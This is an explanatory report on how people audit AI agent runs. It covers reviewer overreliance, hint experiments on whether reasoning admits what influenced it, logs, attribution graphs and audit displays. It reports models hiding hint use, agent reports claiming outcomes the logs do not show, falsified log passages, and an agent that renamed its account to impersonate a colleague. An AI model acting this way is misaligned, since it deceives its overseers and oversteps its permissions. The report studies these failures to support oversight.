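Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. It can look like diligence, as when people ran extra tests that could not have exposed the defect. Careful reviewers can also overrely, because their time is limited and another check seems less worthwhile after many good results.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. HANSEL makes checking easier, which fits that condition, but its gain on wrong answers was small and uncertain. People can spend the effort they save on something other than checking more thoroughly.

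Another approach is to make people think before they accept the agent's decision. *AI Watchdog* describes cognitive forcing functions, which delay the AI's recommendation or ask people to commit to a judgement before they see it. For the Harbour Metals payment, the reviewer would first get the bank's rule, the company filing and the sanctions entry, and would record "pay" or "refuse" before seeing the agent's decision and path. A reviewer who reads the filing and the sanctions entry without a highlighted route to follow is more likely to compare the birth years.

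In tests with single decisions, forcing functions reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations did. But three versions failed to reduce bias in a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, especially among those who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the versions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A reviewer with 50 cases to clear might click through the first question just to reach the answer.

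Committing to an answer first is also impractical for a run of several million tokens, because the reviewer would have to redo the agent's work. The reviewer could more realistically write down what might have gone wrong, and what evidence would reveal it, before opening the agent's report. This targets the stage where most of the Python participants fell short. Both Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding forcing functions to their displays, but neither team has tested the combination.

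Feedback may help as well. After the first three Python tasks, participants saw their results, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but recognised more of the defects, and their confidence barely changed. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Participants seemed to be more attentive only briefly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 comes from just six people, so this is weak evidence at most.

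### From laboratory tasks to professional audit

Small samples are the first obstacle to applying these results. If HANSEL's true advantage on wrong answers were the seven points in the table and every judgement were independent, researchers would need roughly 700 judgements of wrong answers with each display for an 80% chance of detecting it, but they had 28. The non-significant result is therefore consistent with either a useful benefit or none.

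Most of the tasks also took only a few minutes, had a single right answer, and allowed participants to redo the work. None of the experiments asked participants to find a missing approval or a gap in the log. An auditor may have to review a run that took days and used private data that has since changed, and judge whether the agent's actions were permitted as well as whether its results were accurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who approve an agent's actions must keep its goals, plan and earlier actions in mind, and that current interfaces aren't designed to support this.

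It isn't clear whether professionals would do better. In the Python experiment, self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Knowledge of the subject therefore appears to matter more than familiarity with the tool. But the experiment included only seven advanced programmers, and the experts in *EduPanel* still missed more than half the planted errors.

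*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a more realistic experiment in which machine-learning researchers had an hour to find errors in a paper written by an AI agent. Some had only the paper and its code, while others could also question an AI agent built for auditing. Each group had only four people, so one unusually good reviewer could have decided the result.

Errors were also far more common in the laboratory than an auditor would hope to find at work. Half the answers in the HANSEL study were wrong, and one Python participant began to check more carefully after suspecting "a trap in the questions". If the bank's agent makes one mistake in 200 payments, its reviewers will see long runs of correct payments and may catch a smaller share of errors than any of these experiments suggest.

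A fairer test for the bank could work like this:

1. Specialists agree on a set of payment runs that are sound, then plant one error in copies of some of them. The errors should include wrong facts, ignored evidence and missing approvals.
2. Reviewers who do this job for a living judge a mixture of sound and faulty runs. Errors are rare, and nobody tells the reviewers how many to expect.
3. Each run appears in both displays, but no reviewer sees the same run twice. All reviewers can open the same transcript and outside sources.
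4. Reviewers give a verdict, point to the error and rate their confidence. The researchers score caught errors, correct locations and false alarms separately, and record the time taken.
5. Some of the errors sit in material that the new display folds away or leaves out, such as the blocked draft of an email.

Such a test needs many reviewers when errors are rare. If one run in 20 is faulty, a reviewer who judges 100 runs has only five chances to catch an error, so each display would need 140 reviewers to reach 700 chances. Researchers could compare displays with fewer reviewers by including more faulty runs, then run a smaller test at a realistic error rate to see how far detection falls.

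## Does the displayed record show what drove the decision?

Even a complete transcript may not show why an agent made a decision. In experiments, models have often changed an answer because of a planted hint and then written reasoning that never mentioned it.

Suppose a junior employee attaches a note to the Harbour Metals payment saying "I'd refuse this one", and the agent refuses because of it. Under the bank's rules, an opinion like that shouldn't count. The record could mislead an auditor in three ways:

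- The agent's written reasoning may give the ownership path and leave out the note.
- Its final report may claim that it compared dates of birth when it never did.
- The log may lack the note, or contain an altered version of it.

An auditor can check the report against the log, and the log against other records, such as the bank's email server. But no log entry shows whether the note influenced the model, so the auditor would have to run an experiment to find out.

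### The hint experiment

Anthropic, which ran a well-known version in 2025, compares the method to slipping a student the answer before an exam and seeing whether the student admits to using it.

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they count the hint as an influence.
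4. In those cases only, they check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers that include an acknowledgement. The method resembles the removal test for facts in a knowledge graph, except that researchers add something instead of deleting a fact.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are now old, and later work casts doubt on the DeepSeek figure.

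Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, in 41,832 runs. Some runs included a hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. The five written hints changed 10,276 answers, about a third of the runs that included them. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model had acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

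Young also scored the same cases with a keyword search, then used a panel of three other models to score the unclear ones.

| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
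| The question's hidden data lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude's count, models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to their own earlier answer or to an expert's opinion. The employee's note is more like these hints than like a stolen answer key.

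The two scoring methods differ most on the professor hint. The keyword search counts any mention of an expert's belief, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. Young did not check either method against human labels, so the true rate for this hint could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%.

Redwood Research repeated the experiment on 30 models, including recent versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and found that all of them followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models did so especially often and rarely mentioned the hints. Anthropic had written in the safety documents for several 2025 models that such tests no longer worked because its models rarely used the hints. An AI system ran Redwood's experiments under human direction, and the researcher in charge was about 85% confident that the basic conclusions were right.

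Redwood could not reproduce the faithfulness rate that Anthropic's 2025 paper reported for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The rate was much higher with Redwood's main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, but close to the original when an older judge, Claude 3 Opus, rated the same transcripts.

It can be hard to judge whether a model relied on a hint. In one disputed case, DeepSeek-R1 worked through a question on contract law, arrived at answer B, and added that the question's hidden data confirmed it. The older of two judges, usually the stricter one, decided that the model had relied on the hint and acknowledged doing so. The newer judge decided that the model would have chosen B anyway. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the same judge scored them.

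All 30 models were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one. The median gap was still 19 points after Redwood excluded questions that a model sometimes got right without help. An agent that used a forbidden source may therefore be less likely to mention it if the answer was right than if the source misled it. This is a problem for an auditor who has to judge how the agent reached a result as well as the result itself.

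### Raw reasoning, summaries and answers

Many interfaces show only the model's final answer, which leaves out even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched 10,506 answers influenced by a hint, and the reasoning behind them, for words related to that hint.

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
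| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have seen a sign of the hint in about a third of the cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the reasoning. These figures are keyword counts, so they include cases where the model mentioned a hint without relying on it.

Young found a similar gap and suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. That is possible, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Researchers could test for suppression by asking the models directly what influenced them.

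Many providers no longer show the full reasoning. In Redwood's test, the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models gave users only a summary. If a summary doesn't mention the employee's note, the auditor can't tell whether the full reasoning did. To check, an outside auditor would need the provider to release the full reasoning, as OpenAI did for METR's investigators.

### When reasoning is still worth reading

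Hint experiments mostly use questions that a model can answer without writing anything down, so a hint can affect the answer without appearing in the written reasoning. On a long task, the model may be unable to hold every intermediate result internally. It then has to write some down to use later, and readers can see them.

Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning can be very useful for monitoring even if it is not fully faithful. A monitor needs only text that tends to reveal behaviour worth catching. For example, the reasoning that METR read showed agents joining the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

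Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. Young describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied widely between tasks. At the bank, an auditor could change the owner's name in the agent's half-finished reasoning and let the agent continue. If the agent still refuses the payment because of Martin Keller, the written ownership chain probably didn't lead to the refusal.

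But even when a task requires some written reasoning, the agent can leave out things that influenced its decision. It may have to write out the ownership chain to follow it, while a one-line note can sway the decision without being written out. Training can also weaken the link between reasoning and behaviour. According to Young, Anthropic's researchers found that when training led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

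If an agent admits in its reasoning that something influenced its decision, that is a good lead for an auditor. Reasoning that mentions no such influence is much weaker evidence that there was none, especially if the agent could easily have left it out.

### The agent's report on its own work

An agent can misstate its work in its final report even if its reasoning was sound. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports leave out most of what agents do in the SWE-chat sessions, which contain 355,942 tool calls.

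As a test of how much a reader could still recover, a language model was given only the report and asked to list the types of action it implied, such as reading a file or running a command. Each list was scored against the log from 0 to 1, with deductions for both missing and invented actions. The average was 0.20.

That score mostly reflects how short the reports are. With four claims for 59 actions, the typical report could score at most about 0.13, even if every claim were correct and the model recovered all of them. So the low score doesn't show that the reports are dishonest.

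A report that omits many of the agent's actions isn't much of a warning sign either. Reports for code that developers later changed or removed omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than other reports did.

Claims about outcomes need more attention. They made up about a third of all claims and often can't be confirmed directly from the log. In one session, an agent said it had created a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code into a project, but its log showed only that it had inspected an automated build and read some files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces mark any claimed outcome that no logged action verified.

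A language model may be too lenient to do this marking alone. In a check of 99 claims, a person found support in the log for 36, while the model found it for 66.

The study's finding that reports resemble the plan more as agents stray from it rests on this measure:

drift = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

C is the share of the report's actions that also appear, in the same order, in the plan or the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It never runs the tests, but reports that it edited the file and ran them. Both reported actions match the plan and only one matches the log, so the drift is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

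The pattern held after the researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report. But the formula produces part of the pattern. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains every step of the plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log, and drift can't be above zero whatever the agent writes. Swapping reports between sessions and repeating the calculation would show how much of the pattern comes from the reports.

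Developers in these sessions usually had no reasoning to compare with the report. Only 11.5% of the sessions contained separate reasoning text, and half of those passages were 40 characters or shorter.

### Can the auditor trust the log?

Checking a report against the log helps only if the log is accurate. METR's investigators found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

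The basic protection is to have software outside the agent's control write the log and store it where the agent can't change it. Many systems also chain the entries so that later changes can be detected. The software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If anyone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the ones that follow. The auditor needs a copy of the latest hash kept somewhere else, because someone who controls the log could recalculate every hash.

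A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every event. An auditor needs a second source to check those things. If the agent's log lists a search of the company register at 10:14, the register's own server should have a record of the matching request. A mismatch gives the auditor a specific event to investigate, but it doesn't prove tampering, since clocks differ and systems lose data.

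### Tracing an answer inside the model

Even a perfect log can't settle whether the employee's note influenced the refusal. Attribution graphs offer other evidence by estimating how activity inside the model led to a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with an invented organisation. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", a small language model completed the acronym with "DAG".

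1. *Train a substitute.* A single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore train another network to imitate part of the model's calculations using features, units that are usually inactive and often respond to one recognisable idea.
2. *Run the prompt.* They record which features are active. Where the substitute doesn't match the original model, they add an error node to stand for the difference. Nobody can interpret what an error node contains.
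3. *Calculate the edges.* An edge's weight is the activity of one feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the next. To make these effects add up, the researchers hold the model's attention fixed. Attention is the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model draws on at each point.
4. *Prune.* A program removes nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
5. *Group by hand.* Three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. All that mattered here was that the word begins with D, so the researchers merged them into one node.
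6. *Test.* They suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the output and the other groups change as the graph predicts.

The finished diagram has three main routes. "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for their own first letter, which lead to features for writing "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the features for any of the three words, the features for its first letter also weakened, as expected from the diagram.

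### What pruning removes

To decide what to remove, the program scales the edges so that the inputs to each node add up to 1, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. It puts these values in a matrix A and adds up the influence along routes of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers routes with two edges, and so on. For example, if a "digital" feature supplies 0.5 of the input to a "say D" feature, and that feature supplies 0.4 of the input to the output "DAG", the route contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

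By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary, and chose them to balance keeping important paths against making the graph readable. They show the effect on another acronym:

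| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures the share of input to the most important nodes that the pruned graph explains. With the default setting, the graph is small enough for a person to follow some of its paths, but 30% of that input is unexplained. Other pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

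The discarded fifth of the influence could include what an auditor is looking for. If the bank's agent was almost equally likely to pay or refuse, a small influence from the employee's note could have decided the outcome and still fallen below the threshold. Merging features by hand can hide more and, as in a knowledge graph, can create paths that no individual feature follows. Ameisen and colleagues say the manual grouping takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

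### Can these graphs expose misleading reasoning?

In at least one case, a model's written reasoning misrepresented how it reached its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to solve a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The prompt said that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, but it wrote as if it had, giving a value of about 0.8, which produces the user's answer when multiplied by 5.

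In the attribution graph, the 0.8 came from the user's suggested answer. The model had divided 4 by 5 to find a value that would lead to that answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one.

Changing the suggested answer would have shown that the model depended on it, even without a graph. The graph also showed how the model used it. An auditor who already suspects the employee's note can therefore start by rerunning the agent without it, which takes less work than making a graph. A graph would be more valuable if it revealed an influence that nobody suspected, but Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess before they began.

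"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples are the successes, and even these show only a small part of what the model was doing. Anthropic said in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words.

One known cause of failure is that the method holds attention fixed, so a graph doesn't explain why the model drew on one piece of text instead of another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces answer B to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but omits the step in which the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Most hint experiments use this type of question, so a graph could miss the step that matters. The cosine graph likewise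 doesn't show why the model attended to the user's answer.

Error nodes can also hide the cause. When the researchers gave the model a harmful request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the model's refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default. If the bank's agent missed the two birth years because a feature that should have responded to them stayed inactive, the graph wouldn't show that.

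Even a clear graph describes only the substitute network, which may reach the same output as the original model by a different route. In tests on the original model, one feature's estimated influence on another predicted the effect of removing the first fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions became much less accurate over many layers, so researchers still need to suppress features and check the result.

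### Automatic labelling in 2026

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had not found an automatic method that could replace grouping features by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use GPT-5 mini for this in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. The model describes each feature based on examples of text that activate the feature, sorts the descriptions into groups, and then merges or removes groups that aren't useful. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features. A person needs one to two hours to annotate a graph fully.

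The team used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer in steps, a model has to identify the state as Texas before naming its capital. In 97 of the 100 graphs, the automatic labels included a group for this middle step. Strengthening that group made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing it made the answer less likely.

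On 15 other graphs, the automatic groups were at least about as easy for language models to interpret as groups made by people. This shows that the features in a group belong together, but not that the labelled graph explains the answer correctly. GPT-5 mini isn't given information about how the features influence one another, and its labels for arithmetic problems were too coarse to capture the known steps.

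When labels take little effort to produce, researchers can also search for influences that nobody suspected. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were, and reviewed ten by hand. They found two worth reporting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so it had apparently planned ahead. This shows that such a search can work, but because they reviewed only ten graphs by hand, it's unknown how many interesting ones the search missed among the other 990.

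Another extension, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), applies attribution graphs to models that process images as well as text. Human experts still have to work out the final explanation.

### From one prompt to a long run

An attribution graph explains the model's choice of one token, such as "DAG". The bank's agent might write 1,000 tokens of reasoning before refusing a payment. At 60 cents per graph, automatically labelling a graph for every token would cost $600, and labelling them by hand would take at least 1,000 hours. The $600 estimate is probably too low, because the 60-cent figure comes from short prompts.

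Longer texts make each graph bigger. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features were active per token, so a 20,000-token transcript would have about 4.7 million before pruning. Ameisen and colleagues suggest building only the most influential parts of the graph for longer prompts, but the program then has to estimate which parts matter without having built the rest.

The auditor would also have to connect the graphs. A graph for the word "refuse" might lead back to "Martin Keller" in the agent's own reasoning. The auditor would then need another graph to explain why the agent wrote that name, which might lead to an earlier sentence, and so on. If each graph kept 80% of the influence, a chain of four would keep about 41%.

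Some causes of a decision lie outside the model. Keller's name came from a database search, and the error came from software that had merged two people's records before the run began. An attribution graph can't show either step, so the auditor would have to link it to the tool log and the sources of the facts. In a run with sub-agents, the auditor may also have to trace the decision through another model's summary.

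Outside auditors also need access to the model's internal activity and a substitute network trained for that model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that, on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, training a substitute would take about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for a larger substitute for a model with 9 billion. If the model's weights are private, only the provider can do this or give others the access they need.

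## Which needs of an audit do present tools leave unmet?

Present tools usually let a reviewer trace a summary back to the record behind it. They are much less helpful for finding evidence against a claim, checking what the agent was allowed to do, or seeing the knowledge graph as it was when the agent made its decision. Few developers have tested whether their tools help reviewers catch more errors.

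### Seven requirements

An auditor's questions about a run translate into requirements for the display. For the refused payment to Harbour Metals, they would be:

- *Source links.* Clicking on any summary or label opens the log entries behind it.
- *Support for claims.* Next to "Martin Keller is on the sanctions list", the display shows the records that support the claim, or shows that there are none.
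- *Visible gaps.* If the log lacks a policy check, or a filter has hidden one, the display marks the place.
- *Contradictions.* The two birth years appear together, beside the claim they undermine.
- *The graph at decision time.* The auditor can open the version of the knowledge graph that the agent searched.
- *Authorisation.* Each action appears with the rule or approval that permitted it.
- *Tested error detection.* An experiment has measured how many errors reviewers catch with the tool.

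An auditor needs to see the graph as it was when the agent used it. Suppose the customer complains and the bank splits the merged Keller node in two. An auditor who opens the corrected graph a month later will find no path from Harbour Metals to the sanctions list, and may conclude that the agent made the path up. Saving a full copy of a large graph for every decision would take a lot of storage. Keeping a dated log of changes to the graph and storing a version number with each of the agent's queries would take less.

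In the table below, "on request" means users have to write the check themselves, and "unknown" means the developers' descriptions don't make clear whether the tool meets the need.

| Tool | Source links | Support for claims | Visible gaps | Contradictions | Graph at decision time | Authorisation | Error detection tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEDGER | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
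| Transect | Yes | On request | Unknown | On request | Unknown | On request | Unknown |
| Docent | Yes | On request | Unknown | On request | Unknown | On request | Unknown |
| Magentic-UI redesign | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not applicable | No | Yes, no clear gain |
| TraceView | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| TrustGraph | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
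| LangSmith | Shows the records directly | Unknown | Not in its Trajectory view | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Langfuse, Phoenix | Show the records directly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

LEDGER does the most to connect claims with evidence, but none of its six types of link means "contradicts". It also logs the agent's requests for permission, but Kim and colleagues do not say that it compares the agent's actions with a policy. The Magentic-UI redesign relies on the agent's own account, so it would not mark a conflict that the agent overlooked. TraceView has a label for contradictions, but people have to apply it by hand.

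### Evidence that agents passed over

The lack of support for finding contradictions matters because failed runs often contain evidence against the agent's error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems on question-answering and programming tasks. Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form, including where the error entered, whether anything in the run contradicted it, and what the agents did about it.

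| Evidence against the error before the run failed | Runs |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| An agent received it and never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on it, but the run still failed | 7 |
| No agent saw it | 1 |

Contrary evidence was present in 68 runs (72%), and in 60 of those (88%) an agent had the evidence and did not act on it. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 runs, the evidence was already present when the error first appeared.

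The study suggests that the log often already contains the information needed to display contradictions. A tool could place each claim beside the recorded observations that conflict with it, so that reviewers don't have to search for them. It could also keep a conflict on the screen after the agent retries, because in the study a new plan typically changed the agent's next action but kept the mistaken belief, and the same loop returned in a different form.

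Errors also tended to occur early. In the larger of the study's two collections, the median error appeared 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. A reviewer who starts at the end of a long run will usually be far from the cause.

The study did not test whether people would catch more errors with such a display. In the web-agent experiments, people missed errors even when the evidence was one click away. The 27 runs without contrary evidence would also have appeared free of errors, and an auditor would need an outside source to find what went wrong in them.

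The 88% figure probably overstates how often agents in general ignore such evidence, because the sample contains only failures. It leaves out runs in which an agent notices a contradiction, corrects itself and succeeds. Wang and colleagues recorded errors whose consequences lasted until the run failed, so it is unsurprising that none of the agents' responses fully removed the error.

Without data from successful runs, nobody can say how many false alarms a contradiction display would raise. False alarms could outnumber real cases, as with scanners for rare behaviour. If 5% of runs fail, 72% of those contain a contradiction, and 30% of successful runs contain an apparent contradiction, only about one in nine flagged runs would be a failure.

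The annotations need checking too. The researchers have not yet measured how well Claude's answers agree with a person's. They did compare the step where Claude judged that the error entered with the step human labellers had earlier marked as decisive. The two were within one step in 59% of 88 runs, although they are defined differently and need not match.

### Showing what the agent did not check

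A log of an agent's actions does not record the steps it failed to take. For example, when Magentic-UI's agent had to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, it usually failed because it did not scroll down to a section of appetiser recipes whose heading was visible.

An agent leaves countless things undone, so a display needs something to compare the run with. Software could use fixed rules to list every link and page section that the agent saw but never opened. That list would include the recipe section, but also every menu and advert on the page, so reviewers would probably soon stop reading it.

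A list of required checks would be much shorter. The bank could require its agent to compare dates of birth before treating a name as a match, and the display could then show "date of birth: not compared". Someone other than the agent should write this list before the run, because an agent that skips a check may also leave it off the list. Claude judged that requirements set at the start would have covered the error in 67% of the failed runs, but nobody has rerun the agents to test this.

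Default settings are harder to list. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that the agent treated the user as a Washington resident at a children's museum, which showed all its prices on one page. At the Seattle Aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, the agent treated the same kind of user as a non-resident. Leaving the box unticked changes the price but adds no action to the log. The researchers suggest testing several paths and showing the range of results, which for the aquarium would be a resident price and a non-resident price. This works for a single tick box, but ten yes-or-no assumptions give 1,024 combinations.

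### Choosing detail by risk

In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply and never restored the account's name.

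The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two, setting the new account name and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A timeline that gives each action equal space would mostly show waiting. A summary might reduce the run to "contacted Alex Turner and waited for a reply", which is false and sounds harmless.

A better rule would collapse repeated or read-only steps and always show external changes one by one, especially those that are hard to undo. But these changes can be hard to recognise. A fixed rule can pick out a tool call named *rename_user*, but if the agent works through a web page, the log may record only a button click that looks the same as a click that opens a menu. A language model could pick out the important clicks, but it might overlook one that renames a user if the agent described it as a routine step.

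Read-only steps can also be dangerous. An agent may read a customer's file without permission, or misread a birth year and then refuse a legitimate payment. A tool that folds steps by risk therefore needs to check at least whether each step changed something and whether a later decision depended on it. The dependence is much harder to establish from a log.

### Keeping the layout stable as a run grows

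Suppose a reviewer at the bank is watching a live graph and notices a blocked email at the top right. The agent then starts ten more searches, the program redraws the graph to make room, and the email moves to the bottom left. The reviewer has to find it again and may not recognise it. Langfuse draws an unchanged trace the same way every time, but this doesn't guarantee that old boxes will stay in place when the trace gets longer.

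Transect's numbered timeline keeps the agent's outputs in the same order because new ones are added at the end, but its scale shrinks as the run grows. On a timeline 1,160 pixels wide, each of 580 outputs gets two pixels. If the run grows to ten times that length, five outputs share each pixel, and a brief event can disappear. A scrolling timeline would keep the event visible but would no longer show the whole run at once.

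A model may also change the labels it assigns during a run. It might label a group of searches "planning" early on, then "checking" once it has read more. Until researchers measure how stable such labels are, a live tool could freeze the groups a reviewer has already opened and show any new label beside the old one.

If a sub-agent's log arrives late, its steps belong in the middle of the timeline, and inserting them shifts every later step. The tool could give each agent its own row and mark late additions, but dozens of rows soon fill the screen.

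### Serving an engineer and an outside auditor

These two readers may need to see the same event very differently, as one kind of failure in the November study shows. In 26 of 58 runs from one set, the model provider's content filter blocked a request, which stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26, the test program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

An engineer needs the error code, the blocked request and the line of code that supplied the answer. An outside auditor first needs to know that the answer did not come from an agent. Otherwise, people can blame the wrong part of the system. In 21 of the 25 runs, the original labels attributed the failure to an agent other than the one that had crashed. The researchers found the crashes with a plain text search, so this result does not depend on Claude's annotations.

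An auditor and an engineer can use the same record but start from different screens. The auditor's screen could start with the outcome, who or what produced it, the rules that applied and any gaps, while the engineer's could start with errors and timings. Using the same step numbers on both screens would help them discuss the same event.

Filters can also hide evidence an auditor needs. An engineer looking for a slow search can sensibly hide a routine policy check, but the auditor may have come to inspect that check. The team under audit therefore shouldn't be able to set the auditor's filters. Privacy may also require the bank to hide customer details from an outsider. If the display marks each removed passage and keeps the original numbering, the auditor can at least ask for access to a particular step.

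### Should people read graphs at all?

Some practitioners chose tables over graphs, and people in the Magentic-UI study caught the fewest errors with a flowchart. Both findings can be cited in favor of giving reviewers tables. In the later test of the redesign, three of the 12 participants wanted to question the agent about its justifications in a chat. A reviewer can address a problem directly with a question such as "Which birth year did you compare?", without having to read a diagram.

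The main argument for AI reviewers is the volume of material to review, as in METR's investigation. In the November study, Claude judged that an independent AI reviewer could have reached the error in 74% of failed runs, and human review in 33%. Both figures are estimates of what might have worked, and Claude is a language model, the same class of system as the reviewer it rated higher.

Critics reply that these alternatives need checking too. A badly written query can leave the decisive row out of a table, and an agent's answer in a chat may not be faithful either. Pilditch and colleagues warn that AI analysis of agent runs risks "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". Wang and colleagues also found incorrect verification in 44 of the 95 failed runs. Some checkers approved invented facts, and others approved answers to the wrong question. Those checkers were part of the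 systems that failed, so an outside reviewer with other evidence might do better.

Slany and colleagues describe a version of this problem in financial auditing. One program forecasts a company's share returns, another forecasts returns for its sector, and each reports which economic indicators it relied on. A language model then combines the two forecasts into a short comparison. Each forecast is explained, but the auditor can't tell how much each one contributed to the comparison, and may overrate or underrate a risk. The researchers call this the "explanation paradox".

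The InteractiveKG study is the best evidence for graphs, but it compared an editable graph with text, not with a table or an AI reviewer. The practitioners' choice of tables is not decisive either, because it shows what they prefer, and Lim, Shin and Hong found that people can prefer formats that make errors harder to find.

Graphs can also give the reviewer more to check. A language model draws LEDGER's "supports" links, so the reviewer has to check them as they would an AI reviewer's verdict.

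How easily a person can check a result matters more than its format. If an AI reviewer flags the two birth years and links to both documents, a person can confirm the problem in a minute without trusting the AI. But if it reports that it found no problems, the person has nothing to check, whether the tool uses tables, chats or graphs. A list of what the tool searched, with a random sample to inspect, would help with any of these formats.

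### What EU law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logging and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, but it does not require any specific type of display, such as a graph or timeline. The bank would first have to establish whether its payment agent counts as high-risk.

These duties do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that an amending law postponed them in July 2026. The current dates appear in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its staff updated in October 2026:

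- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I

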